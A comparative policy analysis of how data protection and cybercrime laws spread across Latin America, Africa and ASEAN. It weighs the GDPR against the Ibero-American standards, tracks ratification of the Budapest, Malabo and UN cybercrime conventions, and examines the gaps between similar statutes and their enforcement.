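Brazil passed its law in 2018, Panama in 2019, Ecuador in 2021, Chile in 2024 and Paraguay in 2025. Chile's isn't yet in operation, and *Chile y EEUU* (Silva and Silva Mir, 2026) refers to its postponement. All five laws came after both the GDPR and the standards, but some of the bills are older than the standards. Brazil's government sent its main bill to Congress in May 2016, a year before the standards, and CEPA reports that discussions of the initial draft cited the GDPR as a model. Chile's bill dates from March 2017, three months before the standards. In Ecuador the president sent a bill to parliament in September 2019, days after the exposure of a leak that affected most of the population, and the leak explains the bill's timing better than the GDPR or the standards do.

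Comparing laws against a checklist may not show which text their drafters followed. *Actualización de los estándares de protección de datos de la Red Iberoamericana* (Remolina Angarita, 2026) compares the laws of 22 countries, including Spain, Portugal and Andorra, as they stood at the end of 2024. Four of the countries (Bolivia, Guatemala, Honduras and Venezuela) had no general data protection law. The table converts some of the study's percentages into numbers of countries.

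| Feature | Countries, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Right of access | 18 |
| Data portability | 15 |
| Authority with powers to investigate and punish | 15 |
| Data protection officer | 10 |
| Impact assessments | 10 |
| Independent authority | 8 |
| Privacy by design | 6 |

Almost all the countries provide access rights, but far fewer provide for the more demanding duties and guarantees. Six countries have privacy by design in their law, and two of them are probably Spain and Portugal, which apply the GDPR directly.

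This checklist can't identify the source, however, because the GDPR and the 2017 standards both have all 19 features on it. Remolina Angarita lists these features in three areas: preventive measures such as impact assessments, routes for sending data abroad, and qualities of the authority. A national law with 12 of them and no others would have a Jaccard similarity of 12/19, or 0.63, to both texts. Any other law would also score the same against both, so even a perfect match would not show which text its drafters had used.

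The two influences are just as hard to separate in rules on portability and data protection officers. The same is true of the network's model contracts, because RIPD's *Guía de implementación de cláusulas contractuales modelo para la transferencia internacional* states that they follow the standards and resemble the EU's 2021 clauses.

### A rule found only in the regional text

The standards do contain at least one rule that the GDPR lacks. Article 5 recommends that national law cover a foreign company if a contract makes that law apply to it. The GDPR has no equivalent rule for contracts, although it does cover places where a member state's law applies under public international law, such as embassies.

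| Text | Offering goods or monitoring people | Contract | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, regulation of 2011 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Peru, regulation of 2013 | No | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR, 2016 | Yes | No | No |
| Ibero-American standards, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uruguay, amendment of 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil, 2018 | Yes, in broader terms | No | No |
| Ecuador, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No |
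| Chile, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |

The contract rule appears in Mexico's regulation six years before the standards, in almost the same words. It probably came from there, much as some of the wording in ASEAN's framework came from Singapore. The standards combine it with the GDPR's rule on offering goods and monitoring people, and the same combination later appears in Uruguay, Ecuador and Chile. This is the best textual evidence that the standards influenced national laws. Neither Brazil's law nor Panama's has the contract rule. Its absence in Brazil fits the other signs that the law's drafters looked to Europe.

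The evidence is limited, since a drafter in Quito could have combined the GDPR with Peru's regulation without consulting the standards. Uruguay's regulator belonged to the network, so the same officials may have worked on both texts. Successive versions of Chile's bill would show whether the rule was added before or after June 2017. The rule also has little practical importance. Its presence suggests that drafters consulted the regional text, but they may have taken the more demanding parts of their laws from the GDPR.

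### What the bills cite

Explicit citations of the standards are less common than one would expect given the network's ambitions. The clearest is in a Costa Rican bill presented in May 2022, which lists the Ibero-American standards among its sources, along with treaties and foreign law. A committee approved it in January 2023, but Remolina Angarita still describes it as a bill. Argentina's 2023 bill aims more vaguely at harmony with regional and international standards.

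The sources of Honduras's bill include proposals from the Ibero-American network. These cannot have been the 2017 standards, because the sources also include the EU regulation as a draft, so the drafters must have done this work before the EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016. The proposals were more likely the 2007 guidelines. The drafters also compared the laws of Colombia, Costa Rica, Spain, Mexico and Uruguay.

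A proper test would trace rules found in only the standards or only the GDPR through every draft of a bill. If the regional text mattered, its distinctive rules should enter bills after June 2017, including in countries with little prospect of adequacy. If access to European data mattered more, governments should change their bills after talks with the Commission, especially the provisions on the regulator's independence and state access to data. Nobody appears to have run such a test across the region. Remolina Angarita set out to recommend improvements rather than to find causes.

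Even a good test might not separate the two completely, because some supporters of regional rules want them partly to gain adequacy. In 2024 Remolina and four other specialists from the region proposed a binding inter-American convention on data protection. The first advantage they list is that a bloc of 34 countries with 660 million people could negotiate adequacy together. They also want the Inter-American Court of Human Rights to interpret the treaty, which would make it much stronger than the standards.

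### The best case for soft law: access to public information

The region's most convincing example of a successful voluntary text comes from a related field, access to public information. In June 2010 the OAS General Assembly approved a model law that gives people the right to request documents from public bodies. It came with an implementation guide, and the Assembly told the OAS secretariat to help governments with their own laws if they asked. The OAS issued a revised version in 2020.

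Colombia's 2014 transparency law shows clear signs of the model law's influence. Article 13 requires each public body to keep a "register of information assets" that lists the categories of information it publishes, every published record and every record available to the public. The model law has a register of the same name with almost the same three items. Both texts also require public bodies to adopt a "publication scheme", although that idea goes back to a British law of 2000. The model law provides for an independent information commission, but Colombia gave oversight to its existing inspector general's office. This selective adoption is close to the grafting and pruning that Acharya describes.

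El Salvador, Brazil, Paraguay and Argentina also passed access laws between 2010 and 2016. The dates are compatible with the model's influence but don't prove it, because Mexico, Peru, Chile, Uruguay and Guatemala had access laws before 2010 and later drafters could have copied a neighbor.

Access to information may be an easier subject for soft law because the laws of different countries don't need to fit together. A Colombian who requests a document from a Colombian ministry is unaffected by the rules in Peru. The laws also apply mainly to public bodies, so companies have less reason to lobby against them, though officials have reason to resist because the laws expose their mistakes. No European decision rewards countries for copying an EU template, so the regional text's influence is easier to see.

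The model law also had outside support that the data protection standards lacked. In 2006 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in a case against Chile that people have a right to information held by the state. The judgment bound only Chile, but it showed other countries under the court's jurisdiction that they could lose similar cases. From 2011 governments had another incentive, because the new Open Government Partnership, an international initiative for transparency reforms, counted access laws toward eligibility for membership. The court recognized a separate right to control one's personal data only in October 2023, after most of the region had legislated on data protection.

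## Cybercrime: does a binding treaty do better?

Cybercrime law is a better guide to what a binding treaty could add than data protection law, where most regional texts are voluntary. Governments can choose from a declaration, several model laws, an African treaty, a European treaty open to countries outside Europe and, most recently, a UN convention. The Council of Europe has also counted the world's cybercrime laws several times since 2013.

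### The rival instruments

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is the oldest of the three treaties. By June 2026 it had 82 parties, two signatories had not ratified it, and 13 states had been invited to join, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The African Union's Malabo Convention covers cybercrime, data protection and electronic transactions.

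ASEAN's November 2017 declaration acknowledges that members should harmonize their laws on cybercrime and electronic evidence, and encourages them to look into joining existing treaties. The OAS justice ministers set up a group of government experts on cybercrime in 1999 and have recommended the Budapest Convention since 2004. Both organizations therefore use soft law partly to recommend treaties that other bodies wrote.

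The UN General Assembly adopted a global cybercrime convention in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. It takes effect after 40 states become parties, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories and three ratifications as of 4 December 2026. The United States has not signed the convention.

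| | ASEAN (11 members) | African Union (55) | Latin America (20 countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties to Budapest, June 2026 | 1 | 13 | 10 |
| Ratified Malabo, July 2024 | – | 16 | – |
| Signed the UN convention, late July 2026 | 7 | 22 | 11 |
| Ratified the UN convention, December 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The UN signatures in the table come from the United Nations' official list, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*. Indonesia has signed since then (Lai, 2026, *Indonesia signs UN treaty to combat, prevent cybercrime*), which brings ASEAN's total to at least eight. The Philippines is the only ASEAN member that has joined the Budapest Convention. Part of the UN text's appeal is that every government could help write it, whereas Budapest's drafters came mostly from Europe.

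### Offenses and evidence powers

In its summary of Budapest, the Council of Europe (2018) lists the offenses separately from the powers to obtain electronic evidence. The offenses are:

- breaking into a computer system
- intercepting data
- damaging data
- disrupting a system
- misusing devices such as hacking tools
- computer forgery
- computer fraud
- child sexual abuse material
- copyright infringement.

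The powers let the authorities search and seize computers, intercept communications, and order a company to preserve data or hand it over. The Budapest Convention also requires its parties to help one another through extradition, legal assistance and a 24-hour network of contact points.

Suppose a thief in country A empties mobile-money accounts in country B. If only B treats this as a crime, A will usually refuse to extradite the thief. If both treat it as a crime but A's police can't order a phone company to preserve its records, the company may delete them before B's formal request arrives. A would then be willing to extradite the thief, but B couldn't get a conviction without the records. Real cases are harder because, as allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) points out, a single fraud can leave evidence with a bank, a mobile-money provider, a telecommunications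 company and a cryptocurrency exchange in several countries.

Cybercrime offenses are easier to adopt than evidence powers. A parliament can copy nine definitions in one bill, and each country gains when its definitions match its neighbors', much as in the reporting-format game. Evidence powers require trained officers, forensic equipment and judges who understand the requests. They also meet more resistance because they intrude on privacy.

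### Malabo's slow ratification

The African Union adopted the Malabo Convention in 2014, and Senegal deposited the first ratification in August 2016. Mauritania deposited the fifteenth in May 2023, and the convention took effect the following month. The African Union (2024) listed 16 ratifications on 8 July 2024, with São Tomé and Príncipe the only addition since the convention took effect. Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) noted that Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia had not joined.

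The current number of parties to the Malabo Convention is uncertain. Youth Democracy Cohort's *The Malabo Convention* gives 20 for 2026 but doesn't name them, while Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) counted 16 at the end of October 2025. The two may be counting different steps, since a ratification counts only when the state deposits it with the AU, which took Cape Verde almost fifteen months. Quenum's *Madagascar Joins the Malabo Convention on Cyber Security* (2024) reports that Madagascar's government announced in June 2024 that it had joined, but the AU's list from the following month doesn't include the country. Quenum also names Benin and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as parties, although the AU had recorded no ratification from either. The last figure backed by an official list of countries is 16, while 20 is possible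 but unconfirmed.

The most common explanation for the delay is that Malabo puts three subjects into one treaty. Most African countries have written separate laws on data protection and cybercrime, often through different ministries. A government that likes the cybercrime chapter has to accept the other two. If a parliament had an 80 percent chance of accepting each chapter, and its objections to them were unrelated, its chance of accepting all three would be about 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

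The combination can also cause confusion. EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force* warns that Article 2 of Malabo seeks to abolish gambling as a cybersecurity measure. This seems to be a misreading. Article 2 requires states to let people trade freely online, but that freedom does not cover gambling or the work of lawyers and notaries. Still, bundling online trade with cybercrime can bring questions about gambling into the debate over ratifying a cybercrime treaty.

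Other causes have less to do with the treaty's structure. EU Cyber Direct criticizes the drafting as closed, with three workshops for governments and little room for companies or civil society. Diallo (2024), in *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention*, describes a broader process but agrees that the result is weak. People can't rely on the convention in a national court until their parliament has written it into law, and the AU has no effective sanctions against states that fail to do so. The drafters had proposed a body to follow up on ratification with ECOWAS, whose members already had similar rules. Diallo thinks this body would have shortened the wait for the convention to enter into force.

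Delay also made the convention less attractive. The first draft dates from 2011, and by the time the convention took effect, many countries had newer laws of their own. Kenya's cabinet approved it in 2025, but parliament had not done so by September 2026. Naliaka (2026), in *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya*, reports that a widespread belief that Kenya's own laws are better has slowed ratification.

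Bundling can't be the whole explanation, because Budapest covers only one subject and still had only six African parties in mid-2023, after 22 years. Seven more African states joined Budapest between December 2023 and June 2025, while Malabo gained one confirmed party. Both treaties are binding, so Budapest's recent lead must come from something else it offers.

### Laws without the treaties

The Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013–2025* (2026) counts how many states have the Budapest Convention's offenses "largely in place" and, separately, how many have its evidence powers "largely in place". The report includes states that have never joined the treaty.

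| | Offenses, 2013 | Offenses, 2025 | Powers, 2013 | Powers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa (54 states) | 6 (11%) | 34 (63%) | 5 (9%) | 27 (50%) |
| Americas (35) | 10 (29%) | 24 (69%) | 5 (14%) | 19 (54%) |
| Asia (42) | 13 (31%) | 21 (50%) | 8 (19%) | 12 (29%) |

Laws on all three continents have converged in that more countries have the same core offenses. On each continent, fewer states have adopted the procedural powers than the offenses, as one would expect if governments adopt the easier half first. The Council of Europe itself says that governments may hold back on powers their authorities can't yet use.

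In 2025, 34 African states had the offenses, while 16 had ratified Malabo and 13 had joined Budapest. Even if every African member of each treaty was among the 34, at least 18 states with the offenses were not bound by Malabo, and at least 21 were not bound by Budapest.

Seven countries belong to both treaties, so 16 + 13 − 7 = 22 belong to at least one, and at least 12 of the 34 belong to neither. If Malabo really has 20 parties, that minimum falls to eight. Five of the 12 (Burkina Faso, Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia and Mali) belonged to ECOWAS when it issued its binding cybercrime directive in 2011. That leaves at least seven states bound by neither the treaties nor the directive. A few of them may have had a duty under the Arab League's 2010 cybercrime treaty, which Algeria and Egypt have ratified.

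The dates further weaken the case for crediting Malabo with the increase. The number of African states with the offenses had reached 22 by February 2020, more than three years before Malabo took effect, so more than half of the total increase since 2013 came before the convention bound any state. Drafters could have used its text, available from 2014, as a kind of model law, but then its influence would be that of soft law.

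In the Americas, more states also had the offenses (24) than had joined the Budapest Convention (13). In Asia, 21 states had the offenses and four had joined. Across the three continents, at least 49 of the 79 states with the offenses had not joined the treaty that defines them.

This shows that countries can adopt these offenses without a treaty obligation, and that counting ratifications would miss most of the convergence. Treaties may still affect the states that join them.

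The ASEAN and OAS texts don't explain much of it either. Across Asia, the number of states with the offenses rose only from 17 to 21 between January 2018, two months after ASEAN's declaration, and the end of 2025. The number with the powers fell from 13 to 12. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines all had computer crime laws well before the declaration. In the Americas, only ten of 35 states had the offenses in 2013, nine years after the OAS ministers first recommended Budapest, and most of the growth came later. The recommendation may have helped eventually, but the timing suggests that it wasn't enough on its own.

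### What Budapest offers to outsiders

The Budapest Convention's first advantage is that its text is precise enough to copy and covers a subject that one ministry can handle. By the Council of Europe's count, 164 states (85 percent) have used it as a guideline or source, including 44 in Africa. This test is loose, since it includes any state whose law shares the treaty's structure or concepts in at least some provisions. A drafter could have picked these up indirectly, for instance from the Commonwealth's 2002 model law, which borrowed from Budapest. The figure is therefore better evidence of a common vocabulary than of copied laws.

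Malabo might have become the African template, but Budapest was already established. The survey *Cyber Crime & Cyber Security Trends in Africa* measured African laws against Budapest because Malabo was new, untested and very broad. Jamil's (2016) *Comparative analysis of the Malabo Convention of the African Union*, written for the Council of Europe, argued that the two treaties complement each other. To combine them in practice, the Council of Europe's *Malabo and Budapest Convention* recommends treating Malabo as a sign of political commitment and using Budapest to improve national laws. The advice is reasonable, but it comes from the organization behind Budapest.

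The second advantage is drafting help and training. In April 2014, the Council of Europe opened an office in Bucharest that helps ministries write bills and trains investigators, prosecutors and judges. The Council of Europe (2026) reports that the office has supported about 2,700 activities for some 140 countries, and that it had 47 staff at the end of 2025. By December 2025, officials from 186 of the UN's 193 member states, including 53 of the 54 in Africa, had taken part in the Council's cybercrime activities.

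It's hard to tell how much this help achieved. The office presents the 134 states worldwide that now have the offenses as its direct legislative impact, but 70 of them already had these laws in January 2013, more than a year before it opened, so it can take credit for 64 at most. Almost every country has taken part in some activity, so few are left for comparison, and a state that sent two officials to a workshop counts the same as one whose bill the office helped to write. A good test would be to list the countries that received drafting help, with dates, and check whether their bills changed afterwards.

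There is better evidence that help and membership reinforce each other. The office says it supported recent entrants and applicants before they joined or asked to join, especially in reforming their laws. It then gives priority for help beyond legislation to parties and states invited to join. A government can therefore expect a better law to lead to an invitation and then to more training. Parties can also use the contact network and vote in the committee that guides the treaty.

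This resembles the pull of an EU adequacy decision, but many more countries can realistically get the reward. Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique, Seychelles, Malaysia and Timor-Leste all held invitations to join in June 2026. Most of the invitations had an expiry date, which gives governments a reason to hurry. The Budapest Convention's legal force probably matters indirectly. Membership is worth having because members have accepted obligations toward each other, and a voluntary declaration would offer new members less.

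The prospect of membership doesn't explain everything, however. In 2025, 18 African states were parties, signatories or invited to join, so at least 16 of the 34 with the offenses had not even been invited. Some of them may have hoped for an invitation, but others may have been responding to crime. Reported cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in the next INTERPOL assessment, according to allAfrica, and a government that sees such figures has reason to update its criminal code without a treaty.

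Liberia shows how hard it is to assign a cause. allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) reports that the country's president had signed a cybercrime act and a data protection act by August 2026. Liberia is party to neither the Budapest Convention nor the Malabo Convention. It has had a duty to legislate under the ECOWAS directive since 2011, but after fifteen years it is unclear whether the directive or something else led to the new laws.

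### What the counts can't show

The Council of Europe promotes the Budapest Convention and raises money for training, and it also counts the states whose laws include the offenses, which is a reason for caution about its figures. It is open about its method's weaknesses, though. It calls the overview "cursory", says that 134 states "seem" to have the offenses, and warns that a state in the top category may not be fully in line with the treaty.

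Some of the counts also fall unexpectedly. The number of Asian states with evidence powers fell from 13 in 2018 to 11 in 2020, and the European number fell from 39 to 37 by 2025. Parliaments rarely repeal police powers, so the assessors probably reclassified some countries. Africa's rise is far too large for reclassification to explain, but Asia's net gain since 2013 is only four states, so a few reclassifications would change it substantially.

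The number of countries with a cybercrime law also depends on what counts as one. Diallo cites a UN trade agency count of 39 African countries with cybercrime legislation in 2023. In 2020, the Council of Europe put 22 African states in its top category and found another 19 whose laws covered at least some of the offenses, for a total of 41.

The published totals also group countries by continent rather than by regional organization. Asia includes Japan, the Gulf states and Central Asia, and the Americas include the United States and Canada. The totals therefore can't be used to compare ASEAN's members with similar countries outside the organization.

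A more basic problem is that the count leaves out anything a law punishes beyond Budapest's offenses. Suppose two countries have all nine Budapest offenses, and each adds nine that the other lacks. Both would count as having the offenses in place, but their laws would share only 9 of 27 offenses, a Jaccard similarity of 0.33.

Some African laws go well beyond the Budapest Convention's list of offenses. Chatham House names Nigeria and Egypt as countries whose laws cover a wider range of computer-related crimes. During the UN negotiations, Nigeria proposed offenses such as cyberterrorism and cyberstalking, and Egypt proposed blackmail. These additions can help against real harm, but if the wording is vague, they can also be used against journalists and critics.

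### Similar offenses, different safeguards

In 2020 a regional court ruled that Nigeria's cybercrime law contained provisions that could restrict free expression and privacy. Nigeria joined the Budapest Convention two years later. According to Media Defence's summary of Kenya's Andare case, the High Court held that the state must show why a limit on speech is permissible in a free and democratic society, and that no less restrictive means would work. Two countries with the same rule against hacking can therefore differ greatly on what people may write online.

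Safeguards for the evidence powers also vary. Article 15 of Budapest requires parties to protect human rights when using these powers, but leaves the conditions largely to national law. One country may require a judge's approval before the police intercept messages, while another may let a senior officer decide. Malabo also requires states to respect rights, but Youth Democracy Cohort argues that its wording could still allow repression.

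Convergence may not always be desirable, because a country's law can become more like its neighbors' by the Council of Europe's measure and leave some of its citizens worse off. Budapest's evidence powers apply to any crime that leaves electronic evidence, not only to hacking or fraud. If a country adopts these powers and also has a broad offense of spreading false news, the police can use them against people accused of that offense.

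Under the UN convention, states can ask each other for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum prison sentence of at least four years. Each state sets its own sentences, so a government can make a speech offense qualify by setting the maximum at four years. The other state may refuse, for example if it believes the request targets someone's political opinions, but this depends on its officials noticing the problem.

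### Will the UN convention bind more tightly?

Twenty-one African states signed the UN convention within days, as many as had signed Malabo in ten years. Chatham House reports that several African governments cited Malabo's inadequacy as a reason for supporting the new treaty. Signing commits a state to little, though, and no African state had ratified the convention by December 2026.

The three ratifications so far came from Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam, and each of these countries limited what it accepted. The Dutch government's treaty database, in *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, gives the details:

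- Azerbaijan will treat unauthorized access as a crime only if the person broke through security measures to obtain data or had another dishonest purpose. Damaging data counts only if it causes serious harm.
- Qatar rejected the three articles on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, as contrary to Islamic law and national values.
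- Vietnam declared that the convention does not apply directly in its courts.

All three also refused to let other parties take disputes about the treaty to the International Court of Justice. The convention itself offers some of these limits as options, but they still fit Downs and colleagues' argument that states prefer promises that require little change. A count of ratifications would not show that Qatar and Vietnam accepted different offenses.

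Some governments already want to extend the treaty. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalize deliberately spreading false information with AI, and a broader Russian draft that covers extremism and offenses about historical content. The EU, Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before anyone adds offenses. Governments have also not agreed on how civil society may take part in the parties' meetings. Officials will discuss a protocol in January 2027.

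Supporters of the UN convention seem to have noticed that training helped the Budapest Convention spread. Vietnam is working with UNODC on a regional cybercrime center in Hanoi, according to VOV World's *Vietnam promotes global participation in UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Chatham House urges the AU to write model legislation, shared definitions and guidance for African states that carry out the treaty. If the AU does so, these states would rely on soft law to bring a binding treaty into their national statutes.

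It will be hard to tell later which treaty those statutes followed, because the UN text borrows heavily from Budapest. The Cross-Border Data Forum's side-by-side comparison, *UN Cybercrime Convention Budapest Convention and Second Additional Protocol* (2025), shows that the UN definition of a computer system starts with "any device or group of interconnected or related devices", almost exactly Budapest's phrase. The best clues will be the offenses that appear in only one treaty. Only Budapest includes copyright infringement, and only the UN convention has the articles on grooming and intimate images that Qatar rejected. If African and Southeast Asian countries that don't already have those two offenses adopt them in similar words after 2025, the UN text is a plausible source.

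## Do similar statutes lead to similar enforcement?

Similar data protection laws, like similar cybercrime laws, can work very differently in practice. A data protection law needs an authority whose staff can investigate, a government that lets them do so, and people who know their rights well enough to complain, and a parliament doesn't get any of these by copying a foreign text.

### Why a copied law may go unused

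The best-known research on copied laws, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard's *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001), compares whole legal systems in 49 countries. It classes ten, including England, France and the United States, as having developed their own formal law. The other 39 received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Legal institutions worked less well in the receiving countries that neither adapted the foreign law to local conditions nor had a population that already knew its basic principles. How a country had received its law predicted how well its legal institutions worked better than whether the law was English, French or German in origin.

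Their explanation is that people use a law, and press officials to apply it, only if it makes sense in their own circumstances. Without that demand, judges and lawyers have little reason to develop the law. Russia, for example, imported the most sophisticated company law in its region, but companies went on violating shareholders' rights.

*Africa in the Information Age* (Bryant, 2021) applies the theory to African data protection laws, some of which repeat European wording almost exactly. The theory may fit these laws less well than it fits civil codes, since a single statute imports much less law. Scholars also disagree about how foreign the idea of individual privacy was to Africa. Makulilo argues that it came from the West, while critics point to Yoruba family compounds, where relatives share a common area but build their houses to give each household privacy.

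If the theory does hold for data protection, regional bodies face a trade-off. When a ministry adapts a model law to local conditions, people are more likely to use it, but it becomes less like neighboring countries' laws.

Another explanation is *isomorphic mimicry*, the term Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) use in *Looking Like a State* for adopting the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere, which hides the fact that the copies don't function. Donors encourage this when they reward the form. A government may get credit for opening a data protection authority even if the authority never investigates anyone. The paper also describes *premature load bearing*, in which a new organization receives overly complex tasks before it has had time to learn, and fails at them.

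### What African statutes provide

*An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws* (Raji, Wilder and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 of the 38 African data protection laws that existed in March 2024, selecting those available in English. Three researchers coded each law separately and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement in the first round was only 0.35. The coders then met, compared the clauses they had relied on, and decided to count only explicit provisions. Agreement in the second round was 0.77, which is good, although the coders were no longer working independently.

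| Provision | Laws, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A data protection authority | 20 |
| Financial penalties | 20 |
| Criminal penalties | 20 |
| Companies must register with or notify the authority | 20 |
| Sanctions that the authority itself can impose | 17 |
| Victims can sue for compensation | 13 |
| The law reaches organizations abroad | 11 |
| Periodic audits | 10 |

By this measure the laws look very similar, but two laws can both get a "yes" for very different rules. Kenya's authority can fine a company up to 5 million shillings (about $40,000 in 2022) or 1 percent of annual turnover, whichever is *lower*. The GDPR's maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is *higher*. A company with a turnover of 10 billion shillings therefore risks a fine of at most 5 million in Kenya, even though 1 percent of its turnover is 100 million. Zimbabwe's authority has to ask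 a court to act. Four of the 20 laws, those of Eswatini, Malawi, Rwanda and Zimbabwe, make an existing agency the authority instead of creating a separate one.

All 20 laws contain criminal penalties, but Raji and colleagues did not come across a single prosecution under them. This fits the idea of form without function, though they studied statutes and did not search court records systematically.

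The registration duty looks like a case of premature load bearing, because it can oblige a new authority to process forms from every clinic, school and shop before it has investigated anyone. The EU dropped its general notification duty when the GDPR replaced the 1995 directive, but many African laws kept it. Nigeria, Malawi and Somalia limit the duty to organizations of major importance, which is a sensible local adaptation.

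### Brazil and Ghana

The clearest claim that statutes can be similar while enforcement is weak comes from a German working paper, *A Regulatory Clustering of Privacy Laws* (Sonnenberg, 2024). The paper ranks Brazil, California, China, Germany, Ghana, Japan, Switzerland and the United States as a whole on 24 legal instruments, such as consent and data portability, and scores each from 0 to 8 for how much it restricts the use of data.

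Sonnenberg rated the legal tools for enforcement (the authority's powers, fines, criminal penalties, private lawsuits and who can be held liable) and then looked briefly at practice. Brazil and Ghana came last. Brazil's largest fine at the time was about $3,000, and Ghana's authority, which opened in 2014, had not begun significant enforcement.

In a summary for the research institute's website, Sonnenberg wrote that these two countries were closest to the GDPR, and suggested that a foreign system is hard to enforce once it is embedded in another country's law. The full paper places Brazil just below Germany in strictness, but says that Ghana's law often falls well short of the GDPR. "Closest" therefore describes Ghana's general approach better than its actual rules.

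The explanation is also doubtful. China's law takes a GDPR-like approach too, and China ranked first for enforcement. Switzerland, whose system is largely its own, ranked just above Brazil. Brazil's authority dates only from 2020, which could explain its record without any transplant effect.

The enforcement scores are rough, and Sonnenberg calls that part of the work a "vague approximation". A single author assigned the scores. Few fines can mean either that companies comply or that nobody checks. Japan's authority had used its formal penalty procedure only once but issued 217 notices of advice or guidance in a year. Brazilians also bring unusually many private lawsuits under their data protection law, so fines alone understate the pressure on companies there. The paper also credits Germany with a billion-dollar fine that Ireland's authority imposed.

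### What websites do

A better test is to compare how the same companies behave in different countries. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, loaded popular websites from servers in ten countries and counted connections to trackers, the outside companies that follow people from site to site. They did not click any consent banners. Seven of the countries legally require consent before tracking, so the counts there should have been low.

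| Visited from | Rule on tracking | Enforcement, as rated by the researchers | Tracking on the same global sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Consent first | High | 4.2 connections per site |
| Spain | Consent first | High | 5.3 |
| Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa | Consent first | Low | Between Spain and Australia |
| Australia | Users may opt out | Medium | 11.2 |
| United States (California) | Users may opt out | Medium | 11.7 |

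On average, the same 420 sites made 50.5 percent fewer tracker connections in the two EU countries than in the other eight, so differences between national websites cannot explain the gap. Many of the companies that run these sites evidently know how to wait for consent before tracking, and do so in Europe but not in Brazil or South Africa.

This is the strongest evidence that similar rules can produce different practice, but it doesn't isolate enforcement as the cause. The EU also has a separate law on cookies, and its market gives companies more reason to build a separate version of their sites. The enforcement ratings concern online tracking and users' rights, and Singapore is rated low although its authority has fined many organizations for poor data security, including a total of S$1 million in 2019 over a breach of health records.

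### From statute to first fine

The time between passing a law and first fining someone is a crude measure of enforcement, but it can be compared across regions.

| Country | Law | Authority starts | First data protection fine | Authority's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2012 | 2013 | 2016 | Part of the media and technology regulator |
| Thailand | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | Linked to the digital economy ministry |
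| Kenya | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | Separate office |
| South Africa | 2013 | 2016 | 2023 | Independent, answers to parliament |
| Ghana | 2012 | 2014 | No significant enforcement by early 2024 | Separate commission |
| Brazil | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 | Autonomous since 2022 |
| Chile | 2024 | Not yet | – | Council named by the president with the Senate's consent |

The time between passing a data protection law and issuing the first fine ranges from three years in Kenya to ten in South Africa. Formal independence doesn't seem to make authorities faster, since Singapore's authority is part of a larger agency and began fining organizations after four years. Independence matters more when the offender is the state. South Africa's regulator issued its first fine, of 5 million rand, to the country's own justice department, whereas Singapore's law doesn't cover public agencies.

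Fines vary in size as much as in timing. Kenya fined the phone maker Oppo 5 million shillings, the legal maximum. Angola fined the mobile operator Africell $150,000 in 2023, twelve years after passing its law. Nigeria's consumer protection agency imposed Africa's largest privacy-related penalty, $220 million, on Meta in July 2024. Raji and colleagues expect this penalty to encourage enforcement elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of how strong data protection authorities are.

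Older lists of countries that "enforce" their laws may be unreliable. Bryant's March 2021 list of 20 African countries included Ghana, where Sonnenberg later found almost no activity, and Sierra Leone, which still had no data protection law in 2024, according to King'ori's list.

Chile postponed its personal data protection law after missing the deadline to set up its data protection agency. The law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, with the agency in place by 1 June. Marusic (2026), in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*, reported in August that the agency did not yet exist and that associations of large companies wanted a delay because of the legal uncertainty. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) describes an October bill that left companies' duties unchanged but proposed a later start and a council of five members instead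 of three. Congress chose 15 October 2027 as the new date, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) says the council will take office early so that it can explain how to apply the law before it takes effect.

The delay keeps the new agency from taking on work before it is ready, but leaves people without the new rights for ten more months. In Indonesia, by contrast, the law took full effect in October 2024, before the government had set up the planned agency.

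### Networks of authorities

Regional bodies could try to align practice directly by bringing together the officials who apply the laws. All three regions have a network for this. The Ibero-American one is the oldest, African authorities founded theirs in 2016, and ASEAN's 2018 data governance framework provided for a forum of its members' regulators. None of these networks can overrule a national authority, whereas the EU's equivalent, the European Data Protection Board, can issue binding decisions when national authorities disagree about a cross-border case.

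The most ambitious joint step came in May 2023, when the Ibero-American network announced coordinated action on ChatGPT. Such action can save small authorities work, because one of them can analyze a service for all. But it doesn't by itself show that their enforcement has become more similar. Showing that would require similar findings and orders from several members, in the kinds of cases where they had previously differed.

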